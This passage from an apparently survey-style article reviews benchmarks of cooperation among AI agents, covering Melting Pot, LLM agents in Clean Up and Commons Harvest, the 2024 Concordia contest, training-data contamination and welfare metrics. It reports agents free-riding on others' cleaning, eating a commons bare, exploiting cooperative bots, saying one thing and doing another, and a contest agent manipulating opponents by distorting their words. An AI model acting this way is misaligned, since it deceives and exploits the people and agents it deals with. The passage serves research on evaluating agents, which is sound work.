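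A better baseline would be a scripted agent with the same text map and path-finder that always plays whatever beats the opponent's last choice. In Running with Scissors, this script would win every encounter after the first against a bot that always plays rock, without any theory of mind. Against a bot that counters the script's last choice, it would at best break even. If the script's paper beats the bot's rock, for example, the script plays paper again and loses to scissors, then plays rock and wins, and the wins and losses keep alternating. If the two ever draw, they draw every time after that. The 23.2 that Hypothetical Minds earned against this bot is therefore better evidence of reasoning about an opponent than the 50.5 it earned against rock, although PlanReAct's 21.1 suggests that GPT-4 could do much of this reasoning without the components that Hypothetical Minds adds.

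All 30 scenarios have a single focal player, so they don't test whether several such agents would cooperate with each other while strangers are present. The small number of episodes also makes the averages less reliable. In one eight-player scenario, Hypothetical Minds averaged −2.6, largely because of one very bad episode. With GPT-4, an episode of Running with Scissors cost about $10 and took 45 minutes. At that price, running all 30 scenarios 80 times each, as the 2023 contest did with its own scenarios, would have cost about $24,000.

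### Models from 2026 in games with hidden rules

In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI and several open models. The hidden recipes for cleaning tools stayed the same for five trials, as did the value and regrowth of each kind of apple in the Commons Harvest variant. In the main experiment, all five players were copies of one model.

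Learning the rules did not make the agents cooperate for long. To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues used the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where sᵢ is player i's share of all the cleaning. If everyone does a fifth, the result is 5. If one player does 70% and another does 30%, it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 1.7. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Several models earned the most in the second trial and less afterwards, as more of their agents left the river to others. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

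In the Commons Harvest variant, every team ate the last apple before a trial was over, even though the prompt told the agents that a patch eaten bare never grows back. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly beat the scripted player that eats as fast as it can. The Claude team kept its orchard alive longest in the second trial. Its agents were all copies of the same model, and from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway.

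Guo and colleagues also put five different models into one game. This is closer to Melting Pot's idea of a stranger, since no model had any experience of the other four. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B nearly stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among its own copies. In Commons Harvest, the Claude agent gave up on restraint, noting, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Its return was about the same as the others'.

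Each result rests on three sampled sets of rules out of tens of millions, so small differences between models mean little. Because every player in these games adapts to the others, nobody can say what the best response to four other language models would have been. In an official scenario, the bots' behaviour is known and the designers can state a good response. It's therefore unclear whether the Claude agent was too generous in Clean Up or sensibly kept the river productive. The study did not compare the models with trained agents, and Guo and colleagues describe training agents that can adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge.

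### When the model may have read the answers

A bot is unfamiliar to an agent trained by reinforcement learning if the agent never played with it in training. A language model has usually never played with the bot either, but its training data may include a description of it. Both Melting Pot reports describe each scenario's bots and, in many cases, recommend a response, and the code is public. Cross and colleagues also reprint the descriptions for all 30 of their scenarios, so later models may learn them from that paper too. Researchers call it contamination when training data contain the test or its answers.

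A survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), reports that many tests of theory of mind in language models are contaminated. It also finds that models match children or adults on some standard tests but do poorly on simple altered versions, which memorized answers could explain. Most of those tests consist of questions and answers. Memorized text is harder to use in Melting Pot, where the agent has to act on what it recalls, but it can still help.

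None of the three studies tested for contamination on Melting Pot, so the evidence is indirect. The prompt in Hypothetical Minds names both Melting Pot and the substrate. Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, a year before the version of GPT-4 that the agent used, so the model's training text may have included the descriptions. But if GPT-4 had recalled them well enough to use them, the simplest agent should also have done well, since it used the same model and was given the same name. It earned −1.0 against a randomly chosen fixed strategy and −2.3 against the bot that counters the last choice. The Hypothetical Minds agent also earned around zero or less until it was close to trusting a guess, as expected of an agent that had to learn about its opponent during the game. This suggests that recall did not contribute much in 2024. It is weak evidence about newer models, which have had more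 exposure to the same texts and may be better at using them.

The other prompts give fewer clues. Mosquera and colleagues describe a mysterious grid world without naming it. Guo and colleagues call one of their games Clean Up, but the game draws new recipes for each episode, so a model cannot have memorized them. A model may still have read how free riders behave in Clean Up and what to do about them, so the design guards better against prior knowledge of the physical rules than of the social situation.

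General knowledge of strategies such as tit-for-tat should not count as cheating, since a human player may have it too. Knowing which bots the test contains would spoil it, however. A co-player is therefore unfamiliar to a language model only if neither the training text nor the prompt describes how that co-player, or the set it is drawn from, behaves. By this standard, the prompt alone made the bots in Hypothetical Minds partly familiar.

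The easiest way for a researcher to check for recall is to ask the model, outside the game, to list a substrate's scenarios and the best response to each. A good answer proves contamination, but the model may still be contaminated if it answers poorly. The researcher can also rename the game, its objects and its colours and see whether the score drops.

The third way is to write private bots that resemble the public ones but differ in ways a reader could not predict. In one public scenario of Running with Scissors, some bots change their choice after two encounters. A private version might change after five, and to a different option. Because the private bots might also be harder, the researcher needs to compare the language model with an agent that can't have read anything, such as one trained only by reinforcement learning. Suppose the language model scores 0.8 with the public bots and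 0.5 with the private ones, and the trained agent scores 0.4 and 0.3. The model's score fell by 0.3 and the trained agent's by 0.1, so about 0.2 of the model's public score may be due to what it had read. This estimate is rough, since the private bots may be harder for one kind of agent than for the other. The private bots also have to stay unpublished, because a published description can end up in the training text of the next model.

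## Concordia and the 2024 contest for language agents

Google DeepMind's Concordia, an open-source software library from December 2023, lets players talk to each other, which they cannot do in Melting Pot's games. Its games run in written English. A language model plays each character, and another program built on a language model describes the world and determines what happens in it.

In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several of the people behind Melting Pot used Concordia for a contest that again tested agents with unfamiliar co-players. On a scale from 0 (the worst theoretically possible result) to 1 (the best), the average entry scored 0.43.

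### How an agent decides

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues designed Concordia mainly for social simulation, such as modelling an election in a small town. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), they say they borrowed the idea from tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons, in which each player says what their character tries to do and one person, the game master, tells everyone what happens.

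A Concordia agent stores everything it observes as sentences in a long-term memory. This soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the designer gives the agent components, modules that each write a short text about one topic, such as the agent's plan or its finances. A component can search the memory and have the language model summarize what it finds, or it can run ordinary code. If m is the memory and z = (z₁, z₂, …) are the components' current texts, the agent works in two steps:

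zᵢ ~ p(· | fᵢ(z, m))

a ~ p(· | f(z))

Here p is the language model's probability distribution over replies, "~" means "drawn from", and fᵢ and f turn their inputs into prompts. The first line updates component i and the second produces the action a.

The memory m does not appear in the second line, so a memory affects the action only if some component retrieves it. An agent can break a promise recorded in its memory because no component retrieved the record. Much of the skill in building these agents is therefore in choosing the components.

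The simplest example agent in Concordia has three components, which determine what kind of situation the agent is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. This procedure does not maximize reward, which is the main difference from the trained agents in Melting Pot.

### One turn of a scene

The game master also has a memory and components, but its components describe the world, for example where everyone is. Ordinary code keeps track of quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money or votes, so that the language model can't make them up. If a player tries to spend more money than they have, the game master can tell them it's impossible.

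Suppose five factory workers are considering a strike after a wage cut, and it is Nadia's turn. The scene is invented, but the steps follow the order Concordia uses.

1. The game master updates its components. One says that it is the second evening, another that Nadia, Tom and Ruth are in the canteen.
2. It tells Nadia what she would know: "You are in the canteen with Tom and Ruth. You have 12 coins." It leaves out the boss's private plans.
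3. Nadia's agent stores this, and its components update. One finds in memory that Tom promised to strike yesterday and then went to work.
4. The agent combines the components' texts into a prompt and asks the language model what Nadia does next. The reply is "Nadia asks Tom to repeat his promise in front of Ruth."
5. The game master treats this as an attempt. It works through a series of questions and decides on an event: "Nadia brings up the promise, and Ruth stops eating to listen."
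6. It adds the event to its memory, changes any quantities the event affected, and tells Tom and Ruth what they noticed.
7. It checks whether the episode is over. If not, the next player takes a turn.

Tom's answer should come from Tom's agent, so the game master can start a smaller game inside the main one, with its own clock and game master, in which the three speak in turn. When the conversation ends, its record goes back to the main game.

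Players normally act in a random order within each step. Running their turns at the same time is much faster, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that it often leads to inconsistencies.

### Strangers without a map

The organizers published the contest's results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025. They separate the substrate from the players, as Melting Pot does. The substrate consists of a setting described in words, a set of rules and a game master that applies them. Formally, it has states, observations, actions and a rule for what happens next, like a Melting Pot game, but it has no rewards, so each scenario adds its own scoring.

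Since all observations and actions in Concordia are text, one agent can play every game. Each team therefore submitted a single agent for the whole contest, whereas Melting Pot needs a new population for each substrate.

Scenarios again came in resident and visitor modes. Copies of the focal agent shared code, but each played a different character with its own memories. For the background players, the organizers wrote strategies based on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

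### The five games

| Game | The cooperative problem | What players have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Whether to keep to what they agreed in the discussion beforehand |
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to be together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Which pub to go to |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants gain from trading but disagree about the price | A price, over several rounds |
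| Labor Collective Action | A strike raises wages only if enough workers join, and strikers lose pay | Whether to strike or work each day |
| State Formation | Two villages need an alliance against raiders | Who contributes what, with villagers at home to satisfy |

Players earn nothing directly by talking. In Reality Show, for example, they discuss strategy in one phase and commit to a choice in the next, and their choices determine the payoffs.

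A strike example with invented numbers shows why the talk still matters. Suppose five workers can each work or strike on each of four days. Working pays 1 a day and striking pays 0. If at least four workers strike on the first day, the wage rises to 3 for the other three days, and everyone works.

| Other workers who strike | You strike | You work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

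A worker gains from striking only if exactly three others strike. Each worker therefore needs to find out how many of the others will do what they say, and can also try to persuade the undecided.

The organizers' descriptions of the score don't quite match. In their general protocol, they score an agent by the share of players who cooperate. In the appendix, they say that a language model assigned scores reflecting each agent's own returns, based on the game master's account of events. The difference matters because, in the example, a lone worker beside four strikers gets the highest individual return, 10, but lowers the share of cooperators from 100% to 80%.

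### The contest's rules

All agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which controls what is stored in memory, which prompts go to the model and how the answers are combined. The rules limited how many times an agent could query the model at each step.

The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024. Teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the final agents on 14 hidden scenarios and ranked them with Elo ratings. The top five and a preset baseline called the rational agent went on to a final, where they also played with one another.

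The organizers call the test a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Teams had to design an agent without knowing who its co-players would be or which character it would play. Each copy of the agent received its own life history, so a team could not tune one fixed personality to a familiar role.

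The final test was less unfamiliar than the announcement suggested. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), published by the MIT research centre CBMM, promised to test agents in social situations they had not seen during development. But the hidden scenarios came from the same five games, with changes to the time, the place, the number of players and the background players. A team could therefore prepare for a strike or a price negotiation, though not for the particular one in the test. Even these changes caused difficulty, as several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final test.

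### Results

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted an agent for the final evaluation. The table below gives the finalists' Elo ratings. Each column comes from a different pool of opponents, so ratings cannot be compared across columns.

| Agent | All 26 agents (rank) | Final (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
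| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, built the winning agent, taehun_cgcal. The agent that led the first round came last in the final.

The differences in the first round were small. The best agent was 176 Elo points above the worst, so it should win about 73% of their comparisons. The sixth-placed agent missed the final by 4 points, a gap that gives the fifth-placed agent, hgyun_loss_aversion, a 50.6% chance of winning a comparison between the two. hgyun_loss_aversion went on to finish third.

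Fifteen of the 25 entries rated higher than the rational agent, but only five were significantly better in a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each scenario. The average normalized score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one does not depend on which agents took part, because it runs from the theoretical minimum to the theoretical maximum for each scenario. However, stubborn co-players may make the maximum unattainable, so a perfect agent would not necessarily have scored more than twice as much.

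The organizers also ranked the first round with four other methods. The eventual winner placed second under Copeland's rule and fourth under maximal lotteries. It placed eighth under ranked pairs, a voting rule that accepts the clearest pairwise wins first, and thirteenth under an experimental method that counts every run of a scenario as a separate vote. Under the last two methods, it would not have reached the final.

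### What the leading agents did

The finalists added different kinds of reasoning to the same model:

- **taehun_cgcal** looked for common ground between the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit.
- **fluffyagent_v16** first wrote a structured summary of the world and the other players. It then reasoned about this summary with a prompt that casts the model as a trusted adviser who knows game theory, and combined everything to choose an action.
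- **hgyun_loss_aversion** gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picked the one with the lowest expected loss.
- **super_agent** reasoned about the others' personalities and state of mind and followed a fixed, cautious strategy.
- **in2ai_megamind** had several "expert" personalities and chose the one that seemed best suited to the opponents.

Comparing expected losses can help an agent close a deal. Suppose a merchant rates a sale at a modest price as a loss of 2 and a failed sale as a loss of 6. A sale at a high price would be no loss, but the buyer rejects that price half the time, so its expected loss is 3 and the merchant chooses the modest price.

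The organizers do not explain why in2ai_megamind fell from first to last. Perhaps choosing a personality to counter the opponents works well with co-players that follow a fixed strategy, but less well with finalists that also adapt.

Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Those that had tried other core ideas before settling on one ranked 10.4 on average, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. This fits with the variety of the leading designs, but teams with more resources may simply have had time to try more ideas.

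### Where the agents failed

Teams often saw their agents say one thing and do another, and struggled to get them to work out what other players intended. In their review, the organizers found that some agents lost track of their goal or made selfish choices, and attributed much of this to the language model.

One of their examples from Haggling shows both the failure and the difficulty of detecting it. A fruit seller called Maeve tells a customer that she paid two coins for each apple and is willing to sell them for one and a half. She then lowers her price to one and a quarter. Either the model invented the cost or Maeve was prepared to lose money on every apple. The organizers used a language model to summarize the agents' behaviour, and its summary mentions neither problem and praises Maeve for balancing assertiveness with flexibility and reaching a pragmatic agreement.

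The same method produced ratings of the agents' fairness, empathy and consistency. The organizers report that agents with better ratings also tended to earn higher returns, which they take as a sign that cooperation benefited the agents. Examples like Maeve's are a reason to have people check a sample of these ratings before accepting that interpretation.

Before the contest, the organizers labelled each game with the skills it should require. They found that average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in games labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. They see this as evidence that the scenarios test cooperation. The labels can't support much more than that, because some of them separate a single game from the rest. Coordination is a label of Pub Coordination alone, and persuasion is a label of every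 game except Haggling, so it is hard to tell whether agents are bad at persuasion or just do better at Haggling than at the other four games.

### Does the game master add noise or bias?

In Melting Pot, the chances of each outcome depend only on the state and the agents' actions, and anyone can read these chances in the code. In Concordia, the outcome may also depend on how an agent phrases its action. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that language models are often sensitive to exact wording and recommend testing many versions of each prompt.

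Even a small error rate can matter in a game with a threshold. In the invented strike, suppose the game master misreads each worker's decision 5% of the time and exactly four workers strike. It would misread at least one striker in about 19% of episodes, and everyone would usually lose the wage rise. Running more episodes would even out this noise across agents, but each result would still be too low.

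Bias is more serious because it doesn't average out. The language model behind the game master was trained on a lot of fiction, so it might let a dramatic speech succeed where a dull but sensible offer would fail. An agent could also include its own success in the description of its action ("Nadia convinces everyone to strike"), and the game master might accept it. These risks follow from the design and are not findings from the contest.

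The organizers' main safeguard was to use one model for everybody, so that no team faced a more lenient judge than another, but the judge could still favour one team's style. A designer can remove some of this bias by having agents make important decisions by choosing from a list, which Concordia supports, so that code can count the answers. To measure the remaining bias, a researcher could give the game master the same attempted actions many times, with different wording and with the characters' names swapped, and check how often the outcome changes.

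### One language model for everyone

The organizers chose Gemma 2 after comparing it with other models on performance and cost. Because every team used the same model, rich teams couldn't win by paying for a better one, and the results would reflect the teams' designs. The organizers acknowledge that testing only one model is a limitation, and that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce any meaningful reply.

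A model with 9 billion parameters was small even then. *A library for generative social simulation*, Google DeepMind's description of the project, mentions testing Concordia with a model of 340 billion parameters. The choice of model had also made a large difference for Hypothetical Minds, so the average score of 0.426 is a poor guide to what language models can do in 2026.

The ranking could also change with a stronger model, since some of the winning code may have made up for weaknesses of Gemma 2, for example by spelling out steps that a stronger model takes unprompted. All the characters also ran on similar text-trained reasoning, so being persuasive in this contest partly means being persuasive to Gemma 2, and people or other models may respond differently.

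The organizers released the submitted agents and the exact version of Concordia they used, 1.8.9, so a researcher could run every agent with several models and compare the rankings. Ideally, the researcher would change the focal agents' model and the background players' model separately. If the rankings stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they reflected the agents' designs rather than the choice of model.

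### Cooperation or clever bargaining?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, uses the 2023 contest's definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare. But as in 2023, the ranking measures only how well focal agents did for themselves.

In haggling, a seller can raise its own score while lowering the total gain. Suppose a seller paid 2 for a crate of fruit and a buyer can resell it for 5. Any sale creates a gain of 3, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. At 3.5, each side earns 1.5. If the seller demands 4.5 and the buyer agrees 70% of the time, the seller earns 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 on average, but the expected total gain falls from 3 to 2.1.

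The organizers say they chose situations in which an agent can do well only by finding gains for everyone. Selfish choices might help an agent in the short term, they argue, but usually lowered its own result as well. This argument is convincing for a strike that needs every worker or an alliance that both villages need. It is weaker for price negotiations and for any scenario where enough others already cooperate. The organizers also included some hidden scenarios with uncooperative co-players, and told teams to avoid losses from irrational behaviour as well as to cooperate.

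At least one team described the contest as zero-sum, or purely competitive, and its peace_agent tried to manipulate opponents by repeating their statements back to them in altered form. The organizers of the 2023 contest suggested also reporting the background players' average return. This would need no new scenarios, because the game master already computes these payoffs.

### Later versions of Concordia

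After the contest, Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia, which the Cooperative AI Foundation presented in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues explain that the game master now consists of interchangeable components, like the players. A designer can fix one part of the world in code and let the language model improvise another.

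They distinguish three reasons for building such a world: to compare AI systems, to tell a good story, or to model real social processes. One scenario can't serve all three equally well. If the rules change to make a story more satisfying, for instance, the results are a bad basis for ranking AI systems. For comparisons, they recommend standardized scenarios, clear measures of success, controlled variation and tests with different partners.

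Version 2.0 also lets researchers choose among engines, the programs that decide who acts when. Players can take turns, act at the same moment or act whenever they like. Simultaneous action suits a strike vote, where the last player could otherwise see everyone else's choice before deciding. Because components are interchangeable, a researcher can replace one part of a failing agent, such as its planning, and see whether the failure disappears.

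Building Concordia scenarios no longer requires programming. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a web interface with public source code. Researchers in other fields could use it to write new scenarios, but to compare agents they would still have to keep the payoff rules fixed and the background players hidden.

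## What a high score does and does not show

Trivedi and colleagues, who organized the 2023 contest, write that a population does well when its members are good at finding ways to cooperate, both with each other and with strangers, and conclude, "Thus Melting Pot measures cooperative intelligence." The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if cooperative populations always score well, a high score is evidence of cooperation only if uncooperative populations score badly, and the winning team's agents attacked strangers in Territory.

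Their definition of cooperative intelligence adds social welfare to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The contest's score does not include social welfare.

### Scoring well at other players' expense

In the public Prisoner's Dilemma scenario where a focal player joins seven unconditional cooperators, the focal player earns the most by defecting. If both players commit fully to their choices, each defection raises the focal player's reward from 3 to 5 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5, so the highest-scoring policy is a failure by the organizers' definition.

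A small calculation shows how this can affect a ranking. Suppose a focal player meets each of three kinds of bot ten times and knows from the start which is which. The grim reciprocator cooperates until the focal player defects once, then always defects. Each cell gives the focal player's return first and the bot's second. "Reciprocate" means defecting only against defectors, and "Exploit" means also defecting against bots that never retaliate.

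| Policy | Unconditional cooperator | Grim reciprocator | Unconditional defector | Focal average | Bot average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| Always defect | 50, 0 | 14, 9 | 10, 10 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| Reciprocate | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 10, 10 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Exploit | 50, 0 | 30, 30 | 10, 10 | 30.0 | 13.3 |

Exploit has the highest focal return, and Always defect scores above Reciprocate. The designers can partly correct this through their choice of bots. Half of the six public scenarios for this game use grim reciprocators. If three of every five bots are grim reciprocators and the other two are one of each remaining kind, Always defect drops to 20.4, the lowest of the four, and Reciprocate rises to 26. Exploit is hard to carry out in practice, because the two kinds of cooperator look alike until someone defects, but an agent that manages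 it still gets the top score, 30.

Total reward, the organizers' measure of social welfare, would not be a better score. Agapiou and colleagues reject it because it is always zero in purely competitive games. That is a good reason for the whole suite, but none of the contest's four games is purely competitive. The table suggests a better reason for the contest. Adding the two averages gives 56.7 for Always cooperate and 46.7 for Reciprocate. Always cooperate totals more because it gives a defector 5 in every encounter, while two defectors earn only 2 between them. A score based on the total would therefore reward agents for letting others take advantage of them, and the organizers wanted agents that antisocial players can't easily exploit.

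The two Melting Pot reports claim less than the contest's organizers do. They propose focal return as the primary measure because it is easy to interpret and lets researchers compare algorithms. They add that anyone judging whether agents are suitable for a practical use will also need to look at other things, such as what happens to the bots. This is reasonable, because focal return measures how well agents do for themselves among strangers, which is only part of cooperative intelligence.

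### Favouring one's own kind

The best hand-written agents in the contest used an agreed signal to recognize copies of themselves and cooperate with them. They needed to know nothing about the bots except that the bots were not copies. Trivedi and colleagues accept this criticism and describe the signals as a loophole.

In their report, they also write more generally that social skills can be "dual-use", because an agent that can make credible commitments can use them for peaceful agreements or for threats. Similarly, agents that can recognize their own group can cooperate without fear of exploitation, but they can also identify whom to attack.

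The winners' approach has some merit, because resident scenarios test whether a population can protect its cooperation, and telling members from visitors is a natural way to do that. The winning agents also did well in visitor scenarios, but these often include several focal players (three of the seven in Clean Up, for example), so the agents usually still had copies to work with.

An evaluator could find out how much the copies affect the score by reporting scenarios with a single focal player separately. The evaluator could also fill the remaining focal places with other teams' agents, which would not share the signal, much as the finalists of the 2024 Concordia contest played with one another.

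### Knowledge of the game

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to judge a training method by the populations it produces, but entrants in the contest submitted only the populations. A team that used learning has a training program that someone could run on a fifth game. The winning team instead had a programmer write scripts, which would be useless in a fifth game.

The designers can reply that their rules allow anything in training, which is convincing if the contest only aims to find the population that plays its four games best. A factory that needs robots for one building shouldn't care whether a person or an algorithm wrote their policy. The reply is less convincing if the contest aims to measure cooperative intelligence, which the organizers define over a wide range of environments. The problem extends beyond scripts, since the learning teams also relied on hand-written rewards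 or rules.

A contest could test F directly by asking entrants for their training code and running it on a game that none of them has seen. Using the faster JAX games would reduce the training time. But such a contest would also exclude knowledge that a developer would sensibly use in a real application.

### How unfamiliar the strangers were

The contest's hidden scenarios were more similar to the public ones than the organizers had intended, though some of the similarity was deliberate. Trivedi and colleagues explain that they made hidden scenarios of every public type "to ensure similarity" with the set that entrants could practise on.

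Some similarity between the public and hidden bots is normal. The test images in an image benchmark usually come from the same source as the training images, and a model that fails on them has overfitted. Hidden bots of a known type similarly expose agents that have adapted to the quirks of particular public bots. They can't show how an agent copes with a type of behaviour that its designers never considered. For example, anyone who has read that some Clean Up bots wait for two or three others to start cleaning can prepare for all such bots, including the hidden ones.

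Leibo and colleagues write that a population will do well only if its members have already explored behaviour similar to the bots' while playing among themselves. They did not expect agents to cope with arbitrary strangers. An "unfamiliar" co-player in Melting Pot is therefore a new individual whose behaviour is plausible for the game.

The designer could test for more than this by holding back whole types of behaviour. For Clean Up, the public scenarios might contain only altruists and free riders, and the hidden ones might add turn-takers and reciprocators. If a population scored 0.9 with new altruists and free riders but 0.4 with the added types, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much its score depended on preparation. The designer would have to check that the added types are not just harder, for instance by training another population with all four types. The 2023 scenarios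 can no longer serve as hidden ones because they are public.

### Measuring what happens to the bots

Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures in 2021. The background per-capita return is the average return of the bots. If m of the N players are focal, it is

(1/(N − m)) · Σ (1 − cᵢ) · E[Rᵢ], summed over the places i = 1 to N,

where cᵢ is again 1 for a focal place and 0 for a bot's. It would have exposed the winning Territory agents, whose score counted nothing that the bots lost.

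The second measure is positive-income equality, which shows how evenly the bots share their rewards. With k bots, it is

Q = 1 − (Σ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2k · Σ rᵢ⁺).

The upper sum covers every ordered pair of bots, so each pair counts twice. The value rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, or 0 if the return is negative. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

If four bots earn 8, 4, 4 and 0, the six pairs differ by 4, 4, 8, 0, 4 and 4. These differences add up to 24, or 48 when each pair is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128, so Q = 1 − 48/128 = 0.625.

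*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses two other measures that could apply to bots as well. One is the lowest return of any agent. The other is Nash welfare, which in Clean Up and Commons Harvest is

exp((1/N) · Σ log(1 + rᵢ⁺)) − 1.

Nash welfare is calculated by adding 1 to each return, multiplying the results, taking the Nth root, where N is the number of returns, and subtracting 1. For the four bots above, 9 × 5 × 5 × 1 = 225, whose fourth root is 3.87, so the Nash welfare is 2.87. The next table compares the measures.

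| Returns of the four bots | Average | Equality Q | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 8, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.63 | 0 | 2.87 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first three rows have the same average, and the first and last have the same equality. Agents that rob all the bots equally would leave Q at 1, so a researcher should always report Q with the average. Nash welfare combines the two, but a low value doesn't show whether the cause is poverty or inequality.

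Q has other weaknesses. It counts negative returns as zero, so a bot with a return of −10 counts the same as one that earned nothing. This can happen in Allelopathic Harvest, where a player zapped twice within 50 steps loses 10. Q always equals 1 when there is only one bot and its return is positive. It also doesn't measure how reward is divided between focal players and bots, though researchers can fix this by calculating Q over all players.

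The formula also differs between papers. Leibo and colleagues say that Q is 0 if only one bot earns anything, but their formula gives 1/k, which is the 0.25 in the table. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides by k − 1 instead of k, which gives 0 for a single earner and lowers the score for 8, 4, 4 and 0 from 0.625 to 0.5. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses Leibo and colleagues' 2021 formula, so the equality figures in these two 2026 papers are not comparable.

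Q also depends on the period over which returns are averaged. If two players take turns at a costly job, their returns might be 10 and 0 in one episode and 0 and 10 in the next. Q is 0.5 in each episode, but 1 if each player's returns are averaged across both episodes first. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* averages over many episodes to distinguish taking turns from a fixed division in which the same player always loses out. In Melting Pot, the evaluator draws new players for every episode, so a researcher would have to track returns by policy rather than by place in the game.

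Leibo and colleagues found in 2021 that the bots usually earned more beside agents trained on group reward than beside selfish ones, and that equality among the bots usually didn't fall. In Chicken, the bots' average return rose a great deal but equality fell slightly, probably because some bots found a prosocial agent to exploit and others didn't.

Those results leave out all scenarios where focal players outnumber bots, because Leibo and colleagues wanted a large enough sample of bots. But harm is most likely when a lone visitor faces a group whose members know each other. An evaluator can get a large enough sample of lone visitors by running more episodes.

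Measures of players' behavior can supplement measures of their rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports peace, the average number of players who are not out of action after a zap, and sustainability, the average time at which players collect apples. In Territory, peace would fall permanently when a focal agent removes a bot, even one that had earned little so far. Sustainability is high when a group leaves apples for later, so it also measures restraint that a short episode might not reward.

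### Inferring abilities from scores

None of these measures shows why a population did well. It might be good at reciprocating, or just at navigating a map. Averaging its scores over all scenarios that require reciprocity doesn't settle this, because those scenarios may be harder for every population.

Trivedi and colleagues tried to separate the causes with measurement layouts, which are statistical models that infer how much of each ability a population has from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario demands. The contest's layout used eight labels: the four games, plus "resident", "visitor", "defence" and "flexibility". For each label, the layout subtracts the demand from the ability and converts the difference x into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It then multiplies these numbers together with a noise term to predict the score.

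For example, Clean Up ability in the layout was 1.28 for an entry from Team 2 and 2.22 for one from Team 4. If the demand of a Clean Up scenario counts as 1, ability exceeds demand by 0.28 and 1.22, which a logistic function converts to 0.57 and 0.77. Team 1 had the best contest score, so it was presumably Marlshmallows. It did well on visiting, defence and flexibility but was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Team 11, near the bottom overall, was the best at Allelopathic Harvest.

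The organizers tested the method by withholding a tenth of the scenarios and predicting the scores on them, repeating this three times. They compared the layout with a baseline that predicted each entry's average score and with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and often predicts well but gives no profile of abilities. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

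| Prediction method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry's plain average | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The layout removed about 40% of the average's squared error and XGBoost about 70%, so the labels contain information about what makes scenarios hard. The comparison between the two models is not quite fair, because XGBoost was trained on all eight entries together, or 408 scores, while each layout was fitted to only one entry's 51. The test was also small, with a tenth of the 51 scenarios, or about five, per entry. The eight rows of the table in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* have mean errors of 0.055 for the plain average, 0.026 for the layout and 0.013 for XGBoost. The methods rank in the same order, but the plain average does worse than stated.

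### Were the top scorers the most prosocial?

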